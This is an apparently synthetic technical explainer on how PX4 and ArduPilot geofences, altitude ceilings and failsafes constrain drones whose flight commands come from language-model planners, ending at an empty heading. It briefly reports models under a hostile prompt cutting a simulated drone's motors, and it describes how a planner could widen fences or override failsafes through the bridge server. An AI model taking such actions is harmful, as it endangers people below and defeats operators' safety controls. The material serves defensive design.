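# Autopilot geofences, altitude ceilings and failsafes as guards on drones commanded by language models

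## How does a language model's request become a drone's movement?

A small drone's autopilot is the firmware on its flight-controller board that stabilises the aircraft and carries out commands. The same firmware can protect the aircraft by refusing a destination outside a permitted area, stopping or turning the drone at a boundary, and flying it home when the battery runs low. The two dominant open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, receive commands through MAVLink, a messaging protocol that also carries telemetry (position, battery level, flight mode) back from the aircraft. The commands usually come from a person using a ground-control program or from a script that a person wrote.

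Researchers now also put a large language model at that end of the link as the planner. It turns a request in ordinary English into flight commands or a complete mission. The model can misread the request, invent a coordinate, or follow an instruction someone has hidden in its input, so it matters which protections keep working regardless of its output.

DroneServer is a bridge server, software between the planner and the autopilot that turns the model's output into MAVLink commands and may refuse them. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built it at the University of California, Irvine, and describe it in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. They ran it with many language models on both autopilots, mostly in software-in-the-loop tests, where real autopilot code flies a simulated aircraft, but also on three small quadcopters.

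### From the sentence to the motors

An example request is "fly 60 metres north at 20 metres, then land", which is close to one of the tasks Ramos Silva and Burke gave their models.

The sentence goes to a host program, which forwards it to the model with a description of every tool the model may call. A tool is a named function such as "take off" or "go to location"; DroneServer has 98. The model outputs only text, which contains one or more tool calls and perhaps an explanation for the person. Each tool call consists of a function name and its arguments. At this step the model chooses the order of actions (climb, fly north, land) and the numbers. Sixty metres north means the same longitude and a latitude about 0.00054 of a degree higher. The model must also choose a reference level for the height, because autopilots accept heights above sea level and heights above the takeoff point, and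 20 metres above sea level can be underground at the takeoff point.

The median time for one such decision, or turn, ranged from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds across the eleven hosted model configurations in the main trials. Models running on a consumer laptop took 14.5 to 35.3 seconds. The models also have no clock. When the prompt asked for a hover of about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 simulated flights came within two seconds of that duration.

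The bridge server receives the tool call next. DroneServer checks the call against its own limits, which adds a median of 0.12 milliseconds, and translates calls that pass into MAVLink. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a command consists of an identifier and up to seven values. The autopilot replies to confirm that the command arrived and to report its result. If no reply comes, the sender repeats the command. Median round-trip times from tool call to answer ranged from 172 to 502 milliseconds.

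An acknowledgement means only that the autopilot has accepted the command, and the drone may still be far from the target. During a climb to 20 metres, a model that treats "accepted" as "done" will order the northward leg while the drone is still near the ground. Ramos Silva and Burke added a waiting tool for this reason, but failing to check for arrival before sending the next command was still the most common cause of failure in their trials, accounting for 20 of 123.

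From here on the autopilot does the work. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* lay out a cascade in which each controller sets the goal for the one below it:

- The position controller multiplies the distance between the target and the estimated position by a fixed gain. The result is a velocity, which PX4 caps at a set maximum.
- The velocity controller turns the gap between wanted and estimated velocity into an acceleration, and PX4 converts that acceleration into a tilt and a thrust. Height takes precedence here. If T_max is the greatest permitted thrust and T_z the vertical part, horizontal motion gets at most √(T_max² − T_z²).
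- The attitude controller turns the tilt into rotation rates.
- The rate controller turns those rates into turning forces, which a final allocation step divides among the motors.

The lowest of these loops runs 200 to 500 times a second, according to Santoro's university lecture slides, *Control Systems for Multi-rotors*, so it completes 600 to 1,500 cycles during a single three-second turn of the model. A slow model or a poor network connection therefore delays the next command but doesn't unbalance the drone. The autopilot also completes a landing without waiting for the model. On the real flights where Ramos Silva and Burke could compare logs, it shut off the motors 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command to do so arrived.

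### Three ways to command the flight

A planner can give the autopilot this flight as a mission, as single destinations, or as a continuous stream of targets. The protections depend on how much of the route the autopilot has before the drone moves, which differs among these three methods.

A mission is an ordered list of steps, such as a takeoff to 20 metres, a waypoint 60 metres north and a landing. The planner uploads the list, and the autopilot stores it and flies it without further instructions. In one simulated survey flight, Ramos Silva and Burke killed the program that had started the mission, and the drone reached four more items on the list during the four minutes when nothing was connected to the server. Because the whole route is stored before takeoff, the autopilot can inspect it. According to PX4's documentation, the firmware checks a mission at upload and again immediately before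 the start. One check looks for a conflict with a geofence, a stored boundary that the drone must stay inside or outside. If any check fails, the mission cannot start.

When the planner sends destinations one at a time, it waits for the drone to reach each point before sending another or a command to land. The autopilot flies each leg by itself. It can check the point it has received, but not the legs the planner hasn't sent yet.

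The remaining method is external control, in which another computer streams targets to the autopilot. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* says the stream must be running before the drone enters offboard mode, and that PX4 needs a message at least twice a second as proof that the sender is still running. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, PX4 leaves the mode and lands or takes another configured action. Even the fastest hosted model in the DroneServer trials was too slow to meet this rate, taking a median of 0.65 seconds per decision. In practice, an ordinary program has to maintain the stream while the model chooses the goals.

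Streamed targets can also enter the cascade at different points. A position target passes through every controller. A velocity target skips the position controller, and an attitude target skips the velocity controller as well. Through ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software, an external program can even set thrust or individual motor outputs directly, bypassing all of PX4's internal control loops. According to PX4's documentation, this option requires great care.

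ArduPilot's equivalent is Guided mode. ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode* explains that a ground station or a companion computer on the drone can use this mode to command position, velocity or attitude over MAVLink. The two modes are not interchangeable. The "offboard" functions of the software library that DroneServer uses worked on PX4 but did nothing on ArduPilot.

Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, used external control on PX4 with small, locally hosted models. They allowed the planner two commands, a turn of up to 90 degrees and a move forward or back of up to 3 metres, and counted anything else as invalid. Three of the four language models produced valid commands every time, but the best combination of a language model with a vision model found and reached its target in only 8 of 20 simulated runs. Some failures came from valid commands that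 moved the drone too far or not far enough. During the real flights, a person stood by to switch PX4 into a mode that makes the drone hover and returns manual control.

### What the protections measure

To apply any limit to the flight north, the autopilot needs the limit itself, a point to measure from, and the drone's location.

The autopilot stores its limits as parameters, which are named settings. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists dozens of them. `GF_MAX_HOR_DIST` sets the radius of a simple cylindrical geofence, `GF_MAX_VER_DIST` sets its height, and `BAT_CRIT_THR` sets the battery level at which a drone with the recommended settings turns back. The cylinder is centered on the home position, which is usually where the drone was armed or took off. During an automatic return, the drone flies to this position or another safe point. The envelope is the set of all positions that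 the geofences and altitude limits permit.

The drone's location is always an estimate. In PX4, a form of Kalman filter called EKF2 combines readings from several sensors, weighting each by its expected error. Satellite positioning is one source, and a downward-looking camera that tracks the ground can be another. A breach occurs when the estimated position crosses a boundary. If the estimate is wrong, the drone may have crossed earlier or may still be inside.

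### Refusal, reaction and failsafe

Suppose the operator has set a fence radius of 50 metres around the takeoff point and configured the drone to return home if it breaches the fence. The requested point is then 10 metres outside the fence.

If the planner uploads the flight as a mission, PX4 detects the conflict and will not start the mission. If the planner sends the point as a single destination, PX4 rejects it. Both checks take effect before the drone moves north.

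The outcome can be different under external control. A program that streams "north at 5 metres a second" gives PX4 no destination to check against the fence. According to PX4's documentation, the fence action triggers only after a breach, so the drone begins its return only once its position estimate crosses the 50-metre line. A drone at speed will travel some distance beyond the line before it can stop or turn.

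If the fence is widened to 100 metres, the flight breaks no boundary, but PX4 still turns the drone back if the battery falls to its return level halfway out. This is a failsafe, an action the autopilot takes by itself when a set condition occurs. A lost radio or data link, a lost position estimate or, if the operator has configured it, high wind can also trigger a failsafe. For most failsafes, PX4 first holds position for a set number of seconds to give a person time to intervene, and then acts. The possible actions range in severity from a warning, through hold, return and land, to stopping the motors. When two failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the more severe action.

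PX4's documentation also lists the reaction to a fence breach as a failsafe. A fence breach depends on the drone's position, but a low battery or lost link can trigger a failsafe that ends the flight even when the drone is within its permitted flight area.

### Why the model's intentions make no difference

The autopilot makes these checks by comparing numbers: a target with a boundary, an estimated distance with a radius, and a battery percentage with a threshold. It does not use the wording of the request, the model's reasoning, the model's assurances to the user or any text an attacker has slipped into the prompt. It therefore refuses a prohibited coordinate whether the model sent it because of a miscalculated distance or because an attacker manipulated the model.

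Ramos Silva and Burke tested a bridge server with similar numerical limits. Under a hostile prompt, some models completed a confirmation step and cut the simulated drone's motors, but the fixed limits on altitude, speed and position held throughout. Such limits work regardless of what a command means, which helps against hostile prompts but also leaves them unable to distinguish a sensible destination from a dangerous one inside the same fence.

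The independence also depends on the protection being switched on. PX4 treats a fence radius of zero as no fence, and its maximum flight time and high-wind action are off by default. Ramos Silva and Burke warn that relying on ArduPilot's firmware fence fails silently when the parameter that enables it is set to zero.

Failsafes also depend on correct settings. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. When PX4 measures the battery itself, this calculation requires the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. If it stays unset, this failsafe never triggers and PX4 doesn't warn that it is inactive, which leaves only the simpler failsafe based on battery level.

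Good sensor data is harder to guarantee, because the autopilot relies only on its own instruments. On one of the Irvine quadcopters, which ran ArduPilot, nearby electronics heated the barometer, and the rush of air at takeoff then cooled it. For each degree of cooling, the autopilot registered a false climb of 0.5 to 0.9 metres. It descended to correct for this, while every altitude display held steady. Neither the bridge server's checks nor the model caught the error, and an altitude ceiling on that aircraft would have used the same incorrect altitude.

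Finally, the planner must not be able to change the autopilot's protections. MAVLink carries parameter changes as well as flight commands. PX4 also lets a ground station override most failsafes by switching flight modes, and a bridge server takes the ground station's place. If the server passes on every request, the planner can widen a 50-metre fence to 500 metres and then send the destination.

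## Which requests does a geofence refuse before the drone moves?

A geofence can refuse a request only if someone has defined and enabled a boundary and the command gives the autopilot a target or route to compare with it. A new installation of PX4 or ArduPilot has no active boundary. Once a boundary is active, the two autopilots check different parts of a request, and PX4 can refuse a flight sent as a mission but accept the same flight sent as a single destination.

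### Fence shapes

Like PX4, ArduPilot offers a cylindrical fence around the home position. It combines two separate fences, a circle and an altitude ceiling, so an operator can use either one alone. ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* recommends a radius of at least 30 metres.

A cylinder suits an open field, but it can't follow a property line or keep the drone away from a playground in the middle of the site. For that, both autopilots accept polygons and circles, which the operator usually draws on a map in a ground-control program and uploads. The drone must stay inside an inclusion area and outside an exclusion area. According to ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, a polygon can have up to 70 points and a circle can lie anywhere on the map. These shapes can be active at the same time as the home-centred cylinder.

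When an operator sets several inclusion fences, ArduPilot by default permits flight only in the area they all share. Someone who draws one polygon around each of two neighbouring fields, with a small overlap between them, therefore confines the drone to the overlap. An option in the `FENCE_OPTIONS` parameter makes ArduPilot permit flight in both fields instead.

According to PX4's *Geofence*, PX4 also rejects a fence plan at upload if the permitted area leaves out the home position or if a drone already in the air would immediately be in breach. These checks catch a fence drawn around the wrong field, but they miss one that is in the right place and ten times too large.

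ArduPilot has a maximum altitude limit, `FENCE_ALT_MAX`, and a minimum, `FENCE_ALT_MIN`. It automatically disables the minimum in landing modes so that the drone can reach the ground. PX4's geofence parameters include a maximum height but no minimum. ArduPilot's polygons and circles are purely horizontal and independent of its altitude limits, so a planner can't avoid breaching an exclusion area by sending the drone over it.

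### Defaults

ArduPilot has separate firmware for different vehicles, such as Copter for multirotors and Plane for fixed-wing aircraft, and their default fences differ. The table combines the PX4 1.17 values in PX4's *Parameter Reference* with the settings in ArduPilot's *Fences*.

| Fence | PX4 1.17 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Radius around home | `GF_MAX_HOR_DIST` = 0, which means off | Selected in `FENCE_TYPE` on Copter, not on Plane |
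| Maximum altitude | `GF_MAX_VER_DIST` = 0, which means off | Selected in `FENCE_TYPE` on Copter, not on Plane |
| Minimum altitude | No such parameter | Not selected; needs its own enabling step |
| Polygons and circles | None until someone uploads them | Selected on both, but none until someone uploads them |
| General switch | None | `FENCE_ENABLE` must be 1 |

On Copter, setting `FENCE_ENABLE` to 1 turns on the ceiling, the home circle and any uploaded shapes. The minimum altitude stays off until someone selects it and enables it with a separate command or a switch on the remote control.

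The same setting does much less on Plane, because `FENCE_TYPE` selects only the uploaded shapes there. If nobody has uploaded any, a Plane aircraft with its fence enabled has no limit on distance or height. Plane's `FENCE_AUTOENABLE` parameter can also turn the fences on when the aircraft arms. While it is in use, Plane ignores `FENCE_ENABLE`, so a bridge server that reads only `FENCE_ENABLE` can be wrong about whether the aircraft has a fence.

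Manufacturers choose their own default limits. DeltaQuad's *Geofence Failsafe Trigger* lists the maximum radius and altitude as disabled by default on the company's aircraft. Sentera's *Geo-Fence Breached* gives default limits for its PHX aircraft of 6,562 feet (about 2 kilometres) from home and 1,312 feet (about 400 metres) above the ground. A fence that wide would block a coordinate in the wrong city but accept one several hundred metres from the intended point.

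An active fence can also prevent takeoff. When a fence is enabled, Copter will not arm its motors until it has a satellite position fix, even in flight modes that the operator could otherwise start without one.

### What PX4 checks in a mission

PX4 can check the legs between a stored mission's waypoints against the geofences, as well as the waypoints. PX4's safety documentation describes a check of the entire flight path, which for fixed-wing aircraft includes the circles they fly while waiting at a point. The straight line between waypoints is a good prediction of where the drone will go, because PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* explains that the drone follows that line and that PX4 plans no other path.

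Some boards, including px4_fmu-v2, do not support the leg check. The documentation describing the check is for PX4's development version, 2.0, so release 1.17 may behave differently. In an older copy of PX4's source code, the functions that test a fence take a single point (latitude, longitude and altitude). A mission check built only on those functions would pass a route whose waypoints are all permitted, even if one leg crosses an exclusion area. An operator who relies on the leg check should use a software-in-the-loop test to confirm that the installed version refuses such a mission.

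The drone also cuts the corners between legs. It starts towards the next waypoint once it comes within a set distance of the current one, called the acceptance radius, and follows a smooth curve through the turn. When a route bends around an exclusion area, this curve takes the drone closer to the area than the planned corner does, so a leg that passes the check with only a metre or two to spare can still lead to a breach.

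PX4 repeats its mission check when the drone re-enters Mission mode or a new fence plan arrives, but not when someone changes a fence parameter. If the drone is flying to a waypoint 80 metres from home and the operator cuts the fence radius from 100 metres to 50, PX4 keeps the mission, and the new radius has an effect only when the drone breaches it.

If no fence is set, PX4 still compares the distance from home to the first waypoint with the parameter `MIS_DIST_1WP`. This check would detect a first waypoint on another continent, which a planner could produce by putting a minus sign on the wrong coordinate. However, PX4 only sends a notification, and the mission can still start.

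### What ArduPilot checks in a mission

ArduPilot flies stored missions in Auto mode. Its fence documentation explains what the drone does after a breach and how path planning can take it around a fence, but it describes no step that compares an uploaded mission with the fence and refuses it. In *Copter* (Thorsten, 2014), a feature request to the ArduPilot project, a user asked for a check that would refuse to arm the drone, or disable Auto mode, if the waypoints were too far away. The user worried that someone could switch to Auto mode by accident and start an old mission several kilometres away. A copy of the project's issue list still shows the request as open. The request is weak evidence because it concerns distance rather than fences, but it is consistent with the documentation.

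An operator should assume that ArduPilot accepts a mission with a waypoint outside the fence and reacts only when the drone reaches the boundary. To have such missions refused before the drone moves, the operator has to add a check to the bridge server or the ground-control program.

### Single destinations and altitude changes

When a planner sends one destination at a time, PX4 refuses a target outside the fence but does not check the path to it. PX4 will therefore accept a permitted destination even if the drone would have to cross an exclusion area to reach it.

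PX4's check can also miss breaches by fixed-wing aircraft, which can't hover at their destination and have to circle it. PX4 tests only the centre of the circle, so it can accept a point so near the fence that the circle crosses the boundary. Sentera lists circles that cross the fence among the causes of breaches by its own aircraft. It also lists destinations outside the fence, so its aircraft evidently accept some targets that PX4 would refuse.

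PX4 treats an altitude change as a target at the drone's current horizontal position, so with a ceiling of 50 metres it refuses a request to climb to 60. PX4's development version adds an optional inner boundary and refuses targets beyond it unless the operator has set the action for crossing it to "None" or "Warning".

In Guided mode, ArduPilot's Copter also rejects a single destination outside the fence. If a program sends the destination as a position target, the drone stays where it is, and the program may receive no error. It gets no breach warning either, because the drone has not breached the fence. A planner that waits for the drone to arrive will then wait indefinitely. The bridge server can prevent this by downloading the fence and checking each point before sending it, or by giving up when the distance to the target stops shrinking.

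Copter also receives a new height in Guided mode as part of a position target, so it should reject a target above the ceiling in the same way, although this isn't explicit in ArduPilot's fence documentation.

### Streamed velocities

A streamed velocity has no endpoint for PX4 to check, so the fence acts only after a breach. The fence probably also acts only after a breach when positions are streamed, because PX4's documentation describes advance checks for missions, single destinations and altitude changes but mentions none for Offboard mode.

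PX4 1.17 has an experimental feature that could close this gap. With `GF_PREDICT` enabled, the autopilot predicts the drone's motion and reacts if the drone would otherwise cross the fence before it could stop or turn. A multirotor then stops at a safe position. The feature is off by default, and the parameter list warns that it may cause flyaways, in which a drone flies off under no one's control, so it is a poor choice as the main protection against a language model's mistakes.

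ArduPilot's "simple avoidance" feature treats the fence as an obstacle and slows the drone as it gets close. `AVOID_ENABLE` selects which obstacles the drone avoids, `AVOID_MARGIN` sets how many metres from the barrier it should stop, and `AVOID_BEHAVE` sets whether it stops or slides. When set to slide, the drone continues along a fence it meets at an angle but stops if it meets the fence head-on, even if the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward.

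ArduPilot's sources disagree about whether object avoidance, which can stop a drone at its fence, works under external control. *Simple Object Avoidance* limits the feature to Loiter and AltHold, two modes in which a person steers, and refers readers to the path planners for Auto and Guided. *Copter-3.4's polygon fence*, a developer's announcement of an earlier release, describes the drone stopping at the fence both in Loiter and under Guided mode's velocity controller. *Copter Object Avoidance*, a page for developers, lists Auto and return to home among the modes that still lacked avoidance, which is consistent with the announcement.

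The announcement is probably right about Guided velocities, since it addresses that case directly and the user page may just omit it. But it describes a beta version of old firmware, so a planner's operator should confirm the behaviour in simulation. The drone may also fail to stop in time if `AVOID_ACCEL_MAX`, which limits how hard it can brake, is set too low.

### When ArduPilot flies around a fence

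ArduPilot can also find a new route. *Object Avoidance with Dijkstra’s* describes a planner for Copter and Rover, the firmware for ground vehicles, that works in Auto, Guided and return to home. Setting `OA_TYPE` to 2 turns it on. The autopilot identifies safe areas from the fences and exclusion zones, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network of points, to plan a route to the destination. `OA_MARGIN_MAX` sets how far the route should stay from each boundary.

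This planner doesn't support spline waypoints, which produce curved legs, so a mission loses the planner's protection if a language model uses them. The planner also has an option that lets the drone round the corners of its detour to save time, but ArduPilot warns that this can still cause a breach. To reduce the risk, it advises operators to keep waypoints at least 10 metres from any fence and to set the waypoint radius smaller than the fence margin.

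With `OA_TYPE` set to 1, ArduPilot uses a different method called BendyRuler. According to ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Bendy Ruler*, the autopilot probes in many directions around the drone and picks one that is open enough and leads towards the destination. It looks only a set distance ahead, so its route may not be the shortest. Unlike the Dijkstra planner, it can react to obstacles that the drone's sensors detect. ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance using Dijkstra’s with BendyRuler* describes a combined setting that plans a route around the fences and switches to BendyRuler when a sensor detects an obstacle in the way.

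These pages describe all three settings as covering Guided mode, but don't specify whether that includes every kind of Guided target or only single destinations. Plane has none of this fence avoidance, so ArduPilot advises Plane operators to draw fences with room for whatever the aircraft will do after a breach. This usually means making an exclusion area considerably larger than the place it protects.

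### A permitted target behind an exclusion area

Suppose a person asks for a flight to a point 160 metres north of home. The direct line crosses a school playground, which the operator has marked as an exclusion area. The area runs from 50 to 110 metres north of home and extends 20 metres to either side of the line. The target is 50 metres beyond the playground, and no other fence is near it.

The planner might first upload the flight to PX4 as a mission with one waypoint at the target. On a board that checks legs, PX4 finds that the leg crosses the playground and refuses to start the mission. The planner then has to work out its own detour. It could add a waypoint 25 metres east and 45 metres north of home, and another 25 metres east and 115 metres north. This route stays 5 metres clear of the playground, and PX4 accepts it. On a board without the leg check, PX4 also accepts the original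 mission, and the drone flies north until it breaches the fence at 50 metres.

If the planner instead sends the target to PX4 as a single destination, PX4 accepts it on every board because the target is permitted, and the drone flies straight towards the playground. A model whose mission has just been refused might well try this next, since the command is simpler and PX4 will accept it. The bridge server would have to recognise the command as the same flight in a different form.

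A stream of northward velocity commands also takes the drone to the playground's edge under PX4. In both cases the fence reacts only after the breach.

On ArduPilot's Copter, the outcome depends more on which avoidance features are active than on the form of the request. With no path planner, the drone breaches the fence at 50 metres, whether it is flying a mission in Auto mode or heading to a single destination in Guided mode. With the Dijkstra planner on and a 5-metre margin, the autopilot finds roughly the same detour that the language model had to plan itself with PX4. The route is about 173 metres instead of 160, and the drone arrives without the language model receiving any information about the playground.

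When Copter is flown by streamed velocity commands, simple avoidance should stop it just south of the playground, if the feature works in Guided mode as the developer's announcement describes. The drone then hovers there for as long as the commands point north. It hasn't breached the fence or completed the flight, and the planner has to detect from the position reports that the drone has stopped getting closer to its destination. Without simple avoidance, Copter crosses the boundary, as PX4 does.

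In every case in the following table, a suitable fence is already enabled. "In flight" means that the autopilot accepts the request and reacts only when the drone breaches the fence.

| Request | PX4 | ArduPilot Copter |
|---|---|---|
| Mission with a waypoint outside the fence | Refused | In flight; no advance refusal documented |
| Mission with a leg across an exclusion area | Refused on boards that check legs; otherwise in flight | Accepted and rerouted if a path planner is on; otherwise in flight |
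| Single destination outside the fence | Refused | Refused, possibly with no error message |
| Permitted destination beyond an exclusion area | In flight | Accepted and rerouted if a path planner is on; otherwise in flight |
| Altitude change to a height above the ceiling | Refused | Probably refused, as part of a position target |
| Streamed velocity towards a fence | In flight | Accepted, and probably stopped short if simple avoidance is on; otherwise in flight |
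| Destination and path both inside the fence | Accepted | Accepted |

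## What does the drone do once it crosses a fence or ceiling?

PX4 accepts a flight to the point behind the school playground because the point itself is permitted. The drone heads north, and 50 metres from home its estimated position crosses the edge of the exclusion area. The drone's behaviour then depends on the action the operator has configured, its speed, and whether anyone commands it again.

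### A breach in PX4

PX4 compares the drone's position with three kinds of limit: distance from home, altitude above home, and the uploaded polygons and circles. PX4's *GeofenceResult (UORB message)* lists a separate flag for each in the internal message that carries the result. PX4 normally uses its combined position estimate for this check, but the `GF_SOURCE` parameter can make it use the satellite receiver's output directly.

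In PX4, the operator uses the `GF_ACTION` parameter to choose whether the drone does nothing, warns, holds position, returns, lands or terminates the flight. Another parameter, `COM_FAIL_ACT_T`, sets how long the drone pauses before most failsafe actions. Moving the control sticks during this pause doesn't cancel the failsafe, but switching modes from the remote control or ground station usually does.

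PX4's documentation doesn't list which failsafes skip the pause. An operator can find out with PX4's *Failsafe Simulation*, a web page that runs the same failsafe code as the aircraft, including the delays.

If the fence action is Return, the drone brakes beyond the playground's edge, holds there if the pause applies, and flies home. Return mode needs a valid global position and a home position. When PX4 loses its position during an autonomous flight and can't return, it lands, which requires only a local position estimate. If it doesn't have that either, it descends. The documentation describes this sequence for lost position and has no separate one for fences.

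The planner can probably interrupt the drone's response to a breach, because a bridge server can send the same mode switch as a ground station. The override is meant for a person who has noticed the problem, but PX4's documentation doesn't limit it to people.

### When several failsafes trigger

If a drone breaches a fence while its battery is low or its radio link is down, PX4 takes the most severe of the configured actions. The table ranks the actions by severity for a multirotor.

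| Action, mildest first | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| None | Continues |
| Warning | Continues, and PX4 alerts the ground station |
| Hold | Stops and hovers |
| Return | Flies home or to another safe point |
| Land | Lands where it is |
| Disarm (not offered for fences) | Stops its motors at once |
| Terminate | Turns off all controllers and sets the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute |

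If the fence action is Hold and the battery falls to its return level while the drone hovers near the playground, the drone flies home. If the fence action is Return and the battery falls to its emergency level before the drone has left the playground, the drone lands among the children, because Land outranks Return regardless of what is under the drone.

ArduPilot's developers faced a similar problem when they designed Copter's fence. In *geo fence back in for arducopter* (2013), a mailing-list discussion, Randy Mackay proposed an outer circle at which the drone would land. Stefan Gofferje questioned whether a drone should land automatically where its pilot could no longer see it.

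Because termination can destroy the aircraft, PX4 blocks it by default, even if the operator selects Terminate in `GF_ACTION`. To allow it, the operator has to change a separate parameter, `CBRK_FLIGHTTERM`, from its default of 121212 to 0. This also lets PX4 terminate a flight when its failure detector registers a problem in the air, such as the drone flipping over.

PX4's documentation doesn't describe what happens at a breach if the operator has selected Terminate but left the lock in place. The breach could trigger no effective action, so the operator should test that combination in simulation.

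### How far past the fence does the drone travel?

An ordinary fence triggers its action only after the drone has crossed, and a moving drone needs room to stop. With a constant deceleration *a*, a drone flying at speed *v* stops in *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so the stopping distance is

*v*² / 2*a*.

PX4 uses this formula for multirotors, taking the speed from `MPC_XY_VEL_MAX` and the deceleration from `MPC_ACC_HOR`. At 12 m/s and 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 12² / (2 × 3) = 24 metres. On the playground flight, the drone would stop 74 metres north of home, 24 metres inside an exclusion area 60 metres deep.

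A real drone needs more room than this because it can't brake at full strength immediately. PX4 uses `MPC_JERK_AUTO` to limit how quickly the acceleration changes. If that limit is 4 m/s³, braking takes 0.75 seconds to reach 3 m/s². Assuming it also eases off over 0.75 seconds, the average speed is still 6 m/s but the stop takes 0.75 seconds longer, which adds 4.5 metres. A half-second delay between the crossing and the start of braking adds another 6 metres.

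The table applies the same assumptions to other speeds.

| Speed | *v*² / 2*a* | With gradual braking | With a half-second delay as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.2 m | 6.0 m | 8.5 m |
| 8 m/s | 10.7 m | 13.7 m | 17.7 m |
| 12 m/s | 24.0 m | 28.5 m | 34.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 43.1 m | 50.6 m |

Tailwind and position error add to these distances. If the position estimate is 3 metres too far south, the drone is already 3 metres inside the playground when PX4 detects the breach, and the distance at 12 m/s grows to 37.5 metres.

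Lowering the speed limit is the easiest way to reduce the overshoot, since halving the speed cuts the basic stopping distance to a quarter. Fixed-wing aircraft also need room to turn. An archived ArduPilot fence guide recommended drawing the fence about 30 metres inside the true boundary for a model plane like the SkyWalker. It also advised setting the minimum altitude high enough for the aircraft to recover from a fast dive.

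The same formula applies to a ceiling, but drones usually climb more slowly than they fly forward. A drone climbing at 3 m/s and decelerating at 3 m/s² overshoots by 1.5 metres. The autopilot's response to a breach can also make the drone climb higher. In *Geofence Altitude Premature Trigger and Overshoot Loop*, a PX4 user described altitude breaches that triggered unexpectedly and sent a human-piloted drone up to an inappropriate height. The breach then triggered again and the drone climbed further. This single forum report doesn't establish that current versions have the fault.

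### PX4's contingency geofence

In *Program Fence Action*, a forum thread, a PX4 user asked for a smaller boundary that would send the drone home and a larger one that would terminate the flight if the return failed. PX4's development version, 2.0, comes close to this with an optional inner boundary, called a contingency geofence, that has its own, milder action. According to PX4's release notes, 2.0 comes after 1.18, so an aircraft running 1.17 or 1.18 doesn't have the inner boundary.

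The operator turns it on by setting `GF_CONT_H_MARGIN`, the horizontal distance between the two boundaries. The default of 0 leaves it off. The margin applies to the maximum distance from home and to every inclusion and exclusion area, but not to the ceiling, so the operator has to allow for vertical overshoot by setting a lower maximum altitude. The feature is also missing on boards that can't check a mission's legs.

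`GF_CONT_ACTION` sets the response when the drone crosses the inner boundary. The default is Hold, which keeps the drone at the point where it crossed. If the drone still breaches the outer fence, PX4 applies the more severe of the two actions. The inner boundary works in all flight modes, so it also covers streamed velocity commands.

According to PX4, a multirotor's margin should be at least *v*² / 2*a*, with more for gradual braking, tailwind, position error and delay. With the figures above, a drone flying at 12 m/s needs about 38 metres, so an operator might choose 40. PX4 would then reject the detour that passed 5 metres from the playground, because missions must also respect the margin. The new route would have to pass at least 60 metres east of the direct line instead of 25. Limiting the drone to 5 m/s reduces the margin to about 12 metres, so the route could pass 32 metres east.

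PX4 doesn't check whether these settings make sense together. In an inclusion area 70 metres wide, every point is within 35 metres of a side, so a 40-metre margin puts the drone in breach everywhere. PX4 then refuses to arm unless the action is None. It also doesn't check that the inner action is milder than the outer one.

After a drone crosses the inner boundary, PX4's default action also blocks requests to climb or descend, because they would keep the drone at the same horizontal position. The planner has to send the drone back inside before it can change altitude.

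A fixed margin is easier to verify than PX4's experimental breach prediction. In *False Geofence Trigger*, a user of PX4 1.13.2 reported a breach on a flight that appeared to stay inside its fence. The user guessed that the prediction was the cause because the drone had been accelerating hard.

### A breach in ArduPilot Copter

ArduPilot's Copter detects a breach in every flight mode and then carries out the action set in `FENCE_ACTION`. The options include reporting only, returning home, braking, and landing. Several include a fallback. With "RTL or Land", for example, the drone lands if it can't return.

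Copter also has backup fences, which PX4 lacks. When the drone breaches the cylindrical fence or the altitude ceiling, Copter creates another boundary 20 metres further out or higher up. If the drone crosses that one, Copter repeats the fence action and creates the next.

ArduPilot places the first backup fence 20 metres beyond the original fence, however far the drone has overshot. With a 100-metre radius, the backup is at 120 metres, so a drone that needs 24 metres to stop will cross it during its initial braking. Crossing it repeats the fence action. That should change nothing, because the drone is already carrying out the action, but the next backup is only 16 metres beyond the stopping point.

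Copter does not create backup fences for polygons. In *Geofence breach no backup fences*, an operator testing versions from 4.6 to a development build of 4.7 flew a drone into a fence under manual control, and Copter braked as expected. The operator then changed mode, took over and flew up to 200 metres beyond the boundary, and Copter did not react again. Someone from the ArduPilot side replied that the operator had drawn a polygon and that the software creates backups only for the cylinder.

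ArduPilot's documentation is inconsistent about whether anyone can change Copter's mode during a breach. According to the main fence page, Copter doesn't allow it, but the cylindrical fence page tells pilots who want to override the fence to be ready to switch modes twice. A reply in *Flightmode Change After Geofence Breach* explains that a `FENCE_OPTIONS` setting, meant for regulatory compliance and off by default on Copter, blocks mode changes until the breach clears. The 200-metre flight is also hard to explain if Copter always blocks mode changes. Operators should assume that Copter allows them unless a test on the installed version shows otherwise.

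Plane is stricter and by default blocks mode changes until the aircraft is back inside the fence, according to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*. It also stops the pilot's stick movements from altering the automatic return, so the input that caused the breach can't prevent the recovery. Plane records any further breaches during the return but doesn't react to them.

### How the flight mode changes the outcome

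ArduPilot's Copter declares fence breaches in all modes, but whether the drone breaches the fence depends on how much of the flying the autopilot does. In Loiter, the pilot uses the sticks to request a velocity and the autopilot steers. With object avoidance set up, Copter normally stops before the fence in this mode. In Stabilize, the pilot controls both tilt and thrust, so the drone can cross a radius or a ceiling before the autopilot responds. In AltHold, the autopilot controls the height and the pilot controls the tilt, so the autopilot can hold the drone below a ceiling more easily than it can stop the drone at a radius.

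Language models are more likely to use the Auto and Guided modes. In these modes, whether the drone breaches the fence depends on the form of the command and on which avoidance features are active. If the drone reaches the fence during an Auto mission, a fence action that changes the mode interrupts the mission.

PX4 applies the fence action in both manual and automatic modes. If the action switches the drone from external control (Offboard mode) to Hold or Return, the drone stops following streamed targets until a program requests Offboard mode again.

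### What happens without a good position?

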